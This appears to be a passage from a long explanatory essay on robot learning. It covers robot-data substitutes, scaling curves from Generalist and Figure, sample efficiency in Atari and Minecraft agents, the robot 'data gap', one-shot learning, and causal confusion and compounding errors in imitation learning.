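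Finally, a general language model could control the robot directly. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 has changed what some roboticists expect. They were struck by how it tries something, looks at the result and corrects itself on a task it hasn't trained for, although its control of the robot was not especially fast or steady. If this approach works, robots will get better whenever language models do, and the shortage of robot data will matter much less. The approach is weakest in the last few centimetres of a movement, where the model has no time to reason if, for example, a glass slips.

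### The cost of substitutes

Sergey Levine, a roboticist and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, thinks companies are too keen to avoid collecting robot data. In his essay *Sporks of AGI*, he compares three substitutes for that data (simulation, human video and hand-held grippers) to a spork, which combines a spoon and a fork but does neither job well.

Each of these substitutes for robot data depends on a hand-designed correspondence, such as a rule for converting a finger movement into a gripper movement. A skill carries over only if it works on the real robot, the substitute data can demonstrate it, and the network treats the two kinds of data as alike. But more capable networks are better at distinguishing the two, so fewer skills carry over as models improve. Developers can hide the differences, for example by painting the human hand out of a video, but this also removes information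 that a capable network could have used. Levine concludes that substitutes should supplement robot data and can't replace it.

One reader commented under the essay that it is a tautology to say the best training data is real data, and that the useful question is how much of it a robot needs. The reader gave the example of tennis players, who build most of their skill in drills and then adjust to strong opponents. Levine replied that of the readers who found his article obvious, about half thought it obviously right and half obviously wrong. Another reader thought human video would suit robots with fingers better than gripper data. A third suspected that simulators might improve faster than networks learn to tell simulated data from real data, and proposed testing this by adding more and more synthetic data and seeing whether performance on real tasks falls.

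Work by Levine's own company, Physical Intelligence, complicates his argument. It compared models with different amounts of pretraining on robot data. Without pretraining, a model represented human and robot recordings in completely separate ways. As the robot data became more varied, the two representations began to overlap, and models with more overlap did better on tests of generalisation. Better models therefore do not always separate the two more sharply. The result still favours collecting robot data, because adding more of it produced the overlap. The practical dispute is therefore about the proportions of human and robot data, and Levine, Figure and Generalist all have a commercial interest in the answer.

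### Learning from experience

All of these companies start mainly from examples of what people or other machines have done. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitation can reproduce many human abilities but is unlikely to exceed them in important fields. They also say that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system. A system that learns from its own actions, they argue, keeps producing new data, and the data gets better as the system does. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

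Silver and Sutton agree with the sceptics about games. They write that programs like AlphaGo "did not leap the gap" from closed problems with one exact reward to open problems with many vague ones. Language models gained breadth by learning from people, but lost the ability to discover things for themselves. To get both, Silver and Sutton want systems that learn continuously over months or years, act directly in the world and plan with a world model.

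They also suggest where the rewards could come from. The world is full of measurable signals, such as cost, exam results and heart rate. A neural network could combine them into a reward $r_\phi$ that depends on what the user has asked for, and the user's feedback would adjust its parameters $\phi$. Written out, their sketch has two levels:

$$\max_{\phi}\ F(\pi_\phi), \qquad \pi_\phi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_\phi(x_t, u_t)\Big]$$

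Here $x_t$ stands for the signals from the environment at time $t$, $u_t$ for what the user has said, and $F$ for the user's satisfaction with the resulting policy $\pi_\phi$. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might be based on heart rate, sleep and steps, and it changes if they complain of exhaustion.

This partly allows planning for goals that nobody has scored. A new request can change $r_\phi$ at once, but a policy trained on the old reward won't have learned to maximise the new one. The system must either retrain or use its world model to make a new plan. It also has to find signals that track what the user cares about, and nothing in a kitchen measures whether the right things went in the bin.

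Practice is also harder for physical robots than for AlphaProof, whose attempts use only computing time. A robot's attempts take minutes and sometimes break things. A large fleet could share what it learns, but somebody has to put the robots to work before they have learned enough to be useful. Physical Intelligence starts with imitation and then uses reinforcement learning to go further. Sutton is less willing to compromise. He has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that learn continuously, and calls synthetic data "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

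### What the scaling curves measure

Developers of language models could justify huge training runs because the benefits were predictable. As they added data and computing power, their models' prediction error fell along a smooth curve called a *scaling law*. Generalist and Figure say they have found such curves for robots.

Generalist pretrained its GEN-0 model on different amounts of data and then trained each version further on 16 sets of tasks. For a given set of tasks, the final error followed

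$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $D$ is the number of recorded movement sequences used in pretraining, and $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the results. The size of $\alpha$ matters a great deal. If it were 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, ten times more data would cut the error by about 21%, and halving it would take about 1,000 times more data. The formula also can't hold forever, since it lets the error fall to zero. Two people fold the same towel differently, so no network can predict every movement exactly.

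Model size mattered too. Networks with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving.

The error $L$ measures how well a network predicts the next movement in a recording it hasn't trained on, not whether a robot finishes the job. In a recording, the next frame always follows from what the demonstrator did. But a robot that reaches slightly too far has to continue from its own mistake, possibly in a position no demonstrator was in.

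Steady improvement in single movements can improve whole tasks unevenly. Suppose a job takes 50 movements and any failed movement ruins it. If 2% of movements fail, the robot finishes 36% of its jobs. At 1% it finishes 61%, and at 0.5% it finishes 78%. To finish 99%, it could fail on only one movement in 5,000. Real robots can recover from some mistakes, so this calculation is too pessimistic, but it shows how steady improvement could bring quick progress at first and then a long wait for reliability. Generalist acknowledged to The Robot Report that some jobs need a success rate above 99% to be useful at all.

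Generalist checked its curve against real robots, in comparisons where evaluators didn't know which model they were watching. More pretraining raised the average success rate when the models had only 5.6 hours of task data, which is good evidence that pretraining reduces the need for such data. The best results, up to 99% in some cases, came from models that also had all the available task data, more than 550 hours.

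The company also found that quality and variety matter more than volume. When it compared eight pretraining datasets, combining two from the same supplier gave a higher prediction error than either alone, but a better score on a second measure, which penalises a policy for choosing actions that demonstrators wouldn't. Hours of data evidently aren't interchangeable, and developers want more than a low prediction error.

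Figure's curve shows how training on human data transfers to robots. Figure trained four models of the same size, doubling the amount of human data each time and keeping the later robot training fixed. Each doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement. Figure predicted the result of the largest run from the other three, and missed by only 0.54% of the total change. This is impressive, but it covers just three doublings, whereas the curves for language models span many orders of magnitude. Figure also reported that pretraining on human data raised success in unfamiliar homes from about 9% to 56%. That compares no pretraining with the full amount, so it doesn't show how much each doubling in between raises success.

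### Where the predictions differ

Figure attributes its robot's failures to a shortage of data and computing power, and has committed $3.5 billion to computing. It must therefore expect the robot's 56% success rate to rise towards 80% or 90% as it collects more video. Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoid robots, told followers that the same rate is evidence that imitation learning cannot generalise. That doesn't follow, because a single success rate doesn't show how performance changes with more data. If the rate stays near half after the data has doubled several more times, his case will be much stronger. Tests that use the same homes and tasks for each amount of data would show which of them is right.

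The two sides should also disagree about how much task data a reliable robot needs. If pretraining works as its supporters hope, the 550 hours behind Generalist's best results should shrink to a few hours or less without loss of reliability. Generalist has since reported that its GEN-1.5 model can learn from a single demonstration. Lake and colleagues doubted in 2016 that training on other data could help this much. A sceptic today might accept that a few minutes of data are enough for a first success but still expect the last few percentage points of reliability to take hundreds of hours for every new job.

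Brooks makes the most specific bet against training robots on human video, because he thinks dexterous work needs touch. A robot that trained mainly on video and could reliably pick a key out of a full bag would be strong evidence against him. LeCun's position is harder to test. If policies that copy actions come to handle changes and new goals, he is wrong about them. If video-based world models overtake those policies, both he and the believers in scale can say they were right, although he would prefer a model that doesn't predict pixels.

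The camps are closer on timing than their slogans suggest. Levine told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his company's work so far was "the very, very early beginning". Erdil, who expects AI to automate much of senior management before plumbing, could accept that robots are following language models with a delay. He and the optimists differ over how long the delay will be, which depends largely on whether skills carry over to new tasks and places. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, finds that developers have rarely demonstrated this.

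## How much experience does learning take?

After 924 hours of practice at Frostbite, DQN scored less than a tenth of what a person scored after two hours. Other programs have since learned many Atari games in two hours each, and one robot model can attempt a new task after a demonstration lasting a few seconds. Whether machines have caught up with people depends on what counts as experience.

### Measuring sample efficiency

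Let $\pi_n$ be the policy that a system has learned after $n$ units of experience, and $J(\pi_n)$ the policy's average score. The experience it needs to reach a set score $s$ is

$$N(s) = \min\{\, n : J(\pi_n) \ge s \,\}$$

A more sample-efficient system has a lower $N(s)$. Researchers can also fix $n$ and compare scores. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, give each program about two hours of play per game and put its score on a scale where random play gets 0 and a human tester gets 1:

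$$\frac{\text{program's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

The choice of $s$ can change which system looks better, since one may reach a mediocre score quickly while another takes longer but ends up reliable. Comparisons also depend on the unit of experience. DQN's 924 hours on one Atari game came to about 200 million screen frames, but only 50 million *environment steps* (one action and its result), because DQN acted on every fourth frame. Robot developers often count demonstrations instead, which can last a few seconds or a few minutes.

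A *gradient update* is one adjustment of a network's parameters. It requires computation but no new experience, because a program can store its past play and learn from it repeatedly. The number of updates per environment step is the *replay ratio* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*). DQN's ratio was 0.25. BBF, a later Atari program, does best at a ratio of 8, which means 32 times as many updates per step. Some of the progress in sample efficiency has therefore come from using more computation to learn from less experience.

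### Why trial and error is slow

A program that starts with random parameters has to find a reward before it can learn from one. Suppose a game character must make ten particular moves in a row to reach a key, choosing from four directions each time. A program moving at random would need about a million attempts on average ($4^{10}$), and until it succeeds, every failure earns the same reward, so it can't learn which attempts came closer. Real games usually offer more than one route, but the difficulty is the same. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) found that people generally finished the simple video games it tested within 1,000 actions. After 1,000 actions, standard deep reinforcement learning programs are still exploring at random.

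After a reward arrives, the program has to work out which of its earlier actions deserve the credit. Finding a diamond in the building game Minecraft takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.997, which the program DreamerV3 uses, the diamond's value at the start of the game is

$$0.997^{24{,}000} \approx 5 \times 10^{-32}$$

For practical purposes this is zero. The program has to learn from smaller successes along the way, such as making a pickaxe.

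A network with random parameters also lacks the prior knowledge people use to choose which actions to try first, such as taking a key to a door.

### Learning a game from scratch

Ye and colleagues' EfficientZero addresses the shortage of feedback. It is based on MuZero, which learns to predict rewards, values and its own choice of moves. EfficientZero also learns to predict a compact representation of the next screen and compares the prediction with what actually appears, so each step supplies hundreds of numbers to learn from, even if the program scores nothing. Without this extra training, its median score over 26 Atari games fell from 109% of the human tester's to 34%.

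The full EfficientZero program had a mean of 194% after two hours of play per game. DQN had a mean of 220% and a median of 96% on the same games, with 500 times as much play. EfficientZero's results varied widely between games, and it beat the human tester on 14 of the 26. It scored about 14 times the human level on Breakout, which pulls up the mean, but still reached only 5% on Frostbite, the game that Lake and colleagues chose to illustrate the gap.

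The benchmark also leaves out games that require advanced exploration or memory. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) write in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* that EfficientZero restarted levels early to get more varied experience, which makes it hard to compare with other programs.

In November 2026, Feigenbaum and colleagues reported a modest further gain with the same two hours of play. They trained five copies of BBF on each game and averaged their value estimates, so that their errors partly cancelled out. This raised the score from 0.84 to 0.96 of the human level and took about eight times as much computing. The score is the average of the middle half of all results, so games like Breakout can't dominate it. Making one BBF network about five times bigger took 14 times as much computing and lowered the score to 0.72, probably because the network memorised its limited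 data.

Hafner and colleagues' DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. It trains a world model on its own play and then improves its policy on 16-step sequences that the model generates. Every copy the researchers trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,390 hours of play at 20 steps a second. This isn't comparable with the 20 minutes that experienced players take, because that figure leaves out the time they spent learning. The researchers also made the task easier by simplifying the action of breaking a block. It normally requires holding down a key for a long time, which is difficult for a program that picks its actions partly at random.

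Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of play that contractors had recorded, then practised inside its own world model instead of in the game (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). This is closer to what a robotics company would want, since a half-trained robot can do damage. But Dreamer 4 needed more hours of recorded play than DreamerV3 needed of its own. In hour-long test games, it made a stone pickaxe over 90% of the time and an iron one 29% of the time, but found a diamond in only 0.7% of games. A vision-language-action model trained on the same recordings made the iron pickaxe in 11% of its games.

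### Starting with knowledge

Tsividis and colleagues took the opposite approach and built human-like knowledge into their program, EMPA. It assumes that a game contains types of object, that contact between two types has a regular effect (one pushes, destroys or picks up the other), and that certain conditions end the game. It then looks for the description $\theta$ that best explains what it has observed:

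$$p(\theta \mid \text{states}, \text{actions}) \propto p(\text{states} \mid \theta, \text{actions})\; p(\theta)$$

If the character walks into a wall and stops, for example, EMPA can discard every description of the game in which walls have no effect. It tries to produce contact between types of object that it hasn't yet observed touching, because those events are the most informative. It plans by simulating the game under its best current description.

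The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. For a player who completes $c$ of a game's $L$ levels in $t$ steps, they measured learning efficiency as

$$\kappa = \frac{c^2}{L\,t}$$

EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the games. A variant of DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22 of those. In Zelda, a game where the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding creatures, people and EMPA needed fewer than 500 steps. The DQN variant needed 100,000 steps to win four levels and hadn't won the fifth after a million.

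EMPA had two big advantages. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels, and it described games in a subset of the language that the designers had used to write them. With ten types of object, that language allows over $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ games, but about 125 yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one if each answer eliminates half of the remaining games. Nobody has a comparable language for describing kitchens. EMPA shows how much the right prior knowledge helps, but leaves open where a machine could get it.

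Pretraining is one possible source, and Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Reason to Play* on 12 games of the same kind. They gave eight language models trained to reason step by step a text description of each game's state, with colours replacing informative names such as "key". The models' parameters stayed fixed, so anything they learned about a game came from the record of their own moves. The models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. The programs that learned from scratch, including an updated version of the EfficientZero that had done so well on Atari, needed orders of magnitude more.

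The models solved fewer levels than people overall, between 11% and 65% compared with 75%. Some also replayed their first winning route on a second attempt even after noticing a shorter one. Pretraining may not fully explain why the models learned faster than a DQN, because their instructions included general hints about grid games and, unlike a DQN, they can reason at length before each move. But EMPA reached similar speeds with knowledge that people had written by hand, so prior knowledge probably explains most of the difference.

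Newer models have gone further on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The benchmark measures *action efficiency*, which *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines as the number of moves needed to solve a new environment on first contact. According to *Schema* (2026), the score gives later levels more weight and applies a quadratically growing penalty for using more moves than people do. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in July 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September. At its highest reasoning setting, the model used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November, according to ARC Prize.

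Action efficiency no longer separates people from machines, at least in games like these, although ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, had expected it to. But Astra's score depended on software that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, and fell to 62.7% when the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote. At the highest setting, computing cost about $315 for each of the 55 games in the test, while the human volunteers received about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

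Some of the earlier difficulty may have come from seeing the games rather than learning them. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five ARC-AGI-3 games, which Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro completed in a median of 24 steps per level, compared with 23 for people. A robot would still have to interpret what it sees, and ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and goals and lack the complexity of the real world. Still, Lake and colleagues doubted in 2016 that training on other data could let a machine learn a new game as fast as a person, and such training has now done so for games of this type.

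### The 100,000-year data gap

Robots cannot yet benefit as much from pretraining, because so little of the world's recorded data includes a robot's movements. Learning as OpenAI Five did would take them far too long. That system played about 45,000 years of Dota 2. A fleet of 1,000 robots would need 45 years to match that working around the clock, or 135 years working eight hours a day. The same fleet could log DreamerV3's 1,390 hours in under an hour and a half, though learning would take longer, because a program has to improve between attempts for the later ones to be useful. If both methods worked as well on robots as in games, a robotics company could realistically collect enough experience for DreamerV3's method but not for OpenAI Five's.

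Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made a similar calculation for imitation learning. In Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images behind a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot data he knew of held about one year of recordings, and had taken just under a year to collect. Hence

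$$\frac{100{,}000\ \text{years of data}}{1\ \text{year of data per year}} = 100{,}000\ \text{years}$$

Goldberg accepts that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots but disputes how soon. He thinks the usual shortcuts, simulation and online video, won't help much. Simulators get friction and small deformations slightly wrong, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software can't reliably recover precise finger movements from it. He proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for paid work, then learning from the data they collect. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. The Robot Report describes his view as a reply to technology leaders such as Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, who expect humanoid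 butlers and surgeons within a few years.

The calculation's weakest assumption is that data is collected at a fixed rate. Generalist went from 270,000 hours of recordings to half a million in about five months. That is about 63 years of data per year, which would cut the wait to 1,600 years. If the company's collection then doubled every year, it would pass 100,000 years of data in about 11 years. Most of these recordings come from people wearing grippers, so they count towards that total only if such data is nearly as good as a robot's own, and Levine disputes that it is.

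Comparing reading time with robot time is also arbitrary, because there is no agreed way to convert one kind of data into the other. At 250 words a minute, 100,000 years of reading is about 13 trillion words. Half a million hours of robot control at 100 commands a second is 180 billion commands. Counting items instead of hours therefore shrinks the gap from a factor of nearly 2,000 to about 70. But counting items is no better, because a robot command is usually almost identical to the previous one, while a new word often adds information.

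We also don't know whether a robot needs as much data as a language model. Language models are trained on law, chemistry and thousands of other subjects that are irrelevant to clearing a table. A robot model can also start from a vision-language model, which already contains information about objects such as mugs. Goldberg's figure is best read as the gap to a data set of a certain size, and it gives little indication of how much of that gap must be closed to build a useful robot.

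Dreamer 4 is relevant to his claim that robots need video paired with movements. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained its world model on all 2,541 hours of Minecraft video but supplied the players' keyboard and mouse actions for only 100 of them. On two measures of how closely the predicted frames matched the real ones, those 100 hours of actions gave 85% and 100% of the benefit of the full set. The model also predicted the effects of actions fairly well in parts of the game for which it had seen only video. If the same were true of robots, a little robot data could make a great deal of ordinary video useful for training. But every Minecraft player has the same virtual body and keyboard, whereas people in YouTube videos have hands unlike a robot's. The test also measured prediction, and a model can predict well and still be a poor basis for delicate work.

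### Robots that learn from little data

Robots can already learn some tasks with far less experience than these calculations suggest. With a person's help, a physical arm can learn a task by reinforcement learning within hours. HIL-SERL, the method from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), trains the robot on stored demonstrations and human corrections. The demonstrations remove most of the trial and error needed to reach a first reward, and the corrections show the robot how to recover from its own mistakes.

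*ReF-HIL* (September 2026) compared a newer method with HIL-SERL and two others on five real tasks, including precision assembly and handling soft objects. Each task began with 20 successful demonstrations, after which the robot practised while a person could take over with a hand controller. Robot hours alone would understate the work involved, because an operator has to watch and intervene, so the researchers tracked human intervention as well as the robot's success on its own.

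*Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (2025) describes a method that needs even less data per task. The researchers demonstrated 1,000 everyday tasks once each, with over 400 objects, in less than 24 hours, or under a minute and a half per task. Their system, MT3, splits each task into bringing the gripper into position at the object and then carrying out the movement. For both parts, it looks up a suitable stored demonstration instead of using a large network to generate the action. The researchers' 2,200 trials are good evidence about the method's breadth, but at about two trials per task, they can't show whether the robot would do any particular task reliably.

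Generalist relies on pretraining instead. Its GEN-1 model needs about one hour of robot data to learn a new task and succeeds up to 99% of the time on some tasks, according to Remix Reality's *GEN-1 Foundation Model Boosts Robot Reliability and Speed* (2026). Its previous model got its best results with more than 550 hours of task data. The tasks may not be comparable, but believers in pretraining predicted this kind of drop.

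In August 2026 Generalist AI reduced the experience it used to teach a robot a task from an hour to seconds. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model with a 30-second memory of what it has seen and done. An engineer puts a 3- to 12-second recording of one demonstration into that memory, and the robot attempts the task with no further training. The recording can come from a person using hand-held grippers, from the robot or from a simulator. The developers hadn't trained the model to learn in this way.

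The table gives its success rates. The first two rows are averages over ten short tasks, such as unzipping a pouch or taking money out of a wallet. The last row is for a single task that the company had held back.

| Data for the new task | Gradient updates | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| one demonstration of 3–12 seconds | 0 | 59% |
| 5 minutes, about 50 demonstrations | 10 | 83% |
| 1 minute | 1 | 66.5% |

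In terms of $N(s)$, a robot can now reach a success rate of about 60% with one demonstration, but 99% still seems to take at least an hour of data, and only some tasks reach it. Generalist AI calls the tasks simple and the success rates modest, and says that skills learned from a single demonstration break more easily than those from further training. It doesn't report a success rate for the same ten tasks without any demonstration, so we can't tell how much the demonstration helped. A robot might well try to unzip a closed pouch without being shown how.

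### Does pretraining count?

A sceptic can say that GEN-1.5 learned to open a pouch during eight months of pretraining on an enormous stock of recorded work, and that the 12-second demonstration only determined which skill it used. Generalist AI almost agrees, describing the process as "closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows". Ten updates changed the model's parameters by less than 0.15%. The usual reply to the sceptic is that a person who copies the same demonstration also has years of practice.

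One can put both on the same footing by spreading the earlier experience over all the tasks that benefit from it. If a system had $E_0$ hours of general experience and then needs $n$ hours for each of $K$ tasks, the average cost per task is

$$\frac{E_0}{K} + n$$

If a robot model is pretrained on half a million hours of experience and then needs one hour per task, learning ten tasks takes an average of about 50,000 hours each. If it learns 500,000 tasks, the average falls to two hours. A company selling robots can reasonably care mostly about $n$, the hours needed for each new task, because it can copy the pretrained model to every machine. But a comparison of how efficiently machines and people learn has to include $E_0$, the earlier experience, for both.

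A ten-year-old has been awake for roughly 50,000 hours, a tenth of the time in Generalist's recordings, and has spent only some of those hours handling things. Yet the child can clear a table, while GEN-1.5 fails four out of ten attempts at much simpler jobs after one demonstration. So even counting childhood, people get much more skill from their experience than the model does. The difference in experience is even greater for language models. By Goldberg's estimate, a person would need more than a thousand lifetimes to read their training data, so when GPT-6 quickly learns a new puzzle game, it draws on vastly more prior experience than a human player has.

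Evolution is harder to put on this scale. Tsividis and colleagues include it, along with development and culture, among the sources of what people know before they play. But if Erdil is right about the genome, our ancestors mostly passed on the design of a good learner. The nearest equivalent for a machine is its engineers' work to find a good design, which usually goes uncounted too. Botos and colleagues tried 256 configurations of their DQN variant for each game, but its number of practice steps doesn't include those trials. DreamerV3 did better by this standard, since it handled more than 150 tasks with a single configuration.

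The argument over accounting matters most for tasks that are unlike anything in the pretraining data. If GEN-1.5 mostly recalls familiar skills, $n$ should rise steeply as tasks become less familiar, and each really new task will again need hours or days of data. If pretraining has made it a better learner, $n$ should stay low. Generalist AI has begun to test this. It gave a dustpan to a robot that had learned to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, and the robot scooped the block up instead. The company searched nearly 1.9 million pretraining scenes by description and found nothing very similar. But that is one task, and a search by description could miss the same movement described in different words. A stronger test would first rank many tasks by how much they differ from the pretraining data, then measure how much data each one takes to learn.

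## Do learned skills survive changes that were not in training?

A robot can learn a task from very little data and still learn the wrong thing. If the glasses were always to the right of the plates during training, only moving the glasses will show whether the robot has learned to find a glass or just to reach to the right of a plate. More recordings of the same arrangement can't distinguish the two. Statisticians make a similar distinction between observing a variable's value and setting it.

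### Seeing and doing

Suppose a car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver presses the brake. A camera films 1,000 moments of driving, 100 of them with a pedestrian in the road. For each moment, the recording shows whether the light is on and whether the driver brakes next. With a pedestrian ahead, the light is already on 90% of the time, and the driver brakes next 90% of the time. With nobody ahead, both figures are 10%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the light and the driver's next action are related only through whether a pedestrian is there.

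| | Moments | Light on | Light on, and driver brakes next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian | 100 | 90 | 81 |
| No pedestrian | 900 | 90 | 9 |

The light is on in 180 moments, and the driver brakes next in 90 of them, so $P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light}) = 50\%$. An engineer then rewires the light so that it is always on. The driver is watching the road and ignores the light. Over the same 1,000 moments, the driver brakes 90 times for a pedestrian and 90 times without one, so $P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light})) = 18\%$.

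The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the *do-operator*, written $do(x)$, to mark that somebody has set $x$ from outside. If $z$ stands for everything that influences both $x$ and $y$, the two quantities are

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z \mid x), \qquad P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

The two formulas differ only in the last factor. Seeing the light on raises the chance of a pedestrian from 10% to 50%, whereas switching it on by hand leaves the chance at 10%. The second formula is useful only if somebody has recorded $z$. This requirement is a serious problem with medical records, for example, because they often omit a doctor's reasons for choosing a treatment.

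### Copying the brake light

Imitation learning fits a policy to $P(\text{action} \mid \text{observation})$, which is an observational probability. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates how this can go wrong with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the brake is pressed. One policy learns from images of the windscreen and dashboard, and another from the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well in recordings. On the road, the second policy brakes for pedestrians, but the first brakes only when the light is already on, so it doesn't start braking on its own.

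The telltale symptom is that a policy performs worse when it receives more information. De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced this effect in five simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the policy's observations. In Pong, they displayed the previous action as a small number on the screen. The policy given this number predicted held-out demonstrations better than the ordinary policy, but scored lower when it played.

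In an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, a policy that received the car's recent positions predicted the demonstrator's actions better than one without them, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. The prediction error in Generalist's and Figure's scaling curves could likewise fall while a policy gets worse at the task.

De Haan and colleagues used interventions to fix the problem. They trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, which gives $2^n$ possible policies for $n$ inputs. Then they let it act with different subsets and used the rewards to work out which inputs mattered. In two of the control tasks, a few tens of trials were enough to identify the right inputs. But the method needs inputs that separate the relevant things, such as the ball and the printed number, and a camera image of a kitchen isn't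 divided that way. They also tested the fix only in simple artificial settings.

Seven years later, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning" and lists several forms, each of which has needed its own fix. Driving policies that receive the car's speed learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and policies that receive their own history repeat their last action. In one case it analyses, part of the network can match its training target perfectly by copying one of its inputs, so no amount of extra data would discourage the shortcut. Some researchers don't accept the causal explanation and attribute these failures to *covariate shift*, in which the policy's own actions take it into situations that the demonstrations didn't cover.

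### How small errors compound

Covariate shift does damage even when a policy attends to the right things. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, and in situations like those in the demonstrations the policy chooses a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$. After a mistake, it may be somewhere that no demonstrator went, where its error rate could be anything. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound

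$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

where $J$ is the total cost over the task, with each step costing between 0 and 1, $\pi$ is the learned policy and $\pi^*$ the expert's. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to go wrong, and the other from the number of steps that one mistake can spoil. The bound is tight, in the sense that there are problems where the cost really does grow with $T^2$.

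In a 500-step task with an error rate of 0.1% per step, a policy that always recovers immediately makes an average of 0.5 mistakes. A policy that never recovers from its first mistake spends an average of about 107 steps doing the wrong thing. The bound allows up to 250.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a policy on the recordings.
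2. Run the policy and record the situations it gets itself into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

The policy now learns from its own mistakes as well as the expert's successes. After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations that the policies reach. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. It is small when the expert can quickly correct the mistake, as when a robot reaches too far and can usually pull back, and the bound then grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, such as dropping a wine glass, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound grows with $T^2$ again.

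DAgger also needs an expert who is available throughout training. Human takeovers in methods such as HIL-SERL serve a similar purpose, but the corrections cover only situations that arise during training. If someone moves the table a month later, what the robot learned in training must still work.

### What a robust agent must have learned

LeCun argues that a machine needs a world model to cope with change. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of this claim for certain decisions. They define a causal model as a diagram showing which variables directly influence which others, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. An agent's *regret* is how much worse it does, on average, than the best possible policy.

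Suppose that an agent's regret is at most $\delta$ after every intervention in a large set. The set contains every way of resetting a variable without consulting the others, such as fixing its value or shifting it by a constant, and every random mixture of such changes. Then for almost all decision tasks that meet the theorem's conditions, someone who knows only the agent's goal and its choices can reconstruct an approximate causal model $P'$ of its environment, with

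$$\left| P'(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) - P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) \right| \le \gamma(\delta), \qquad \gamma(0) = 0$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of a variable and $\mathrm{pa}_i$ the values of its direct causes. For small regret $\delta$, the error $\gamma(\delta)$ shrinks in proportion to $\delta$. A perfectly robust agent's choices therefore reveal the true model. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with a good causal model can work out a good policy for each such intervention.

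The proof looks for points at which the agent changes its mind. Imagine a robot that must reach left or right for a glass it can't see. One intervention puts the glass on the left, and another puts it on the right. Reaching left has an advantage of $\Delta_1$ in the first case and $\Delta_2$, a negative number, in the second. If the robot knows that the first intervention happens with probability $q$ and the second otherwise, its best choice switches when

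$$q\,\Delta_1 + (1 - q)\,\Delta_2 = 0$$

An observer who finds the switching point can calculate the ratio of the two advantages. Repeating this with many mixtures of interventions on many variables gives every probability in the model.

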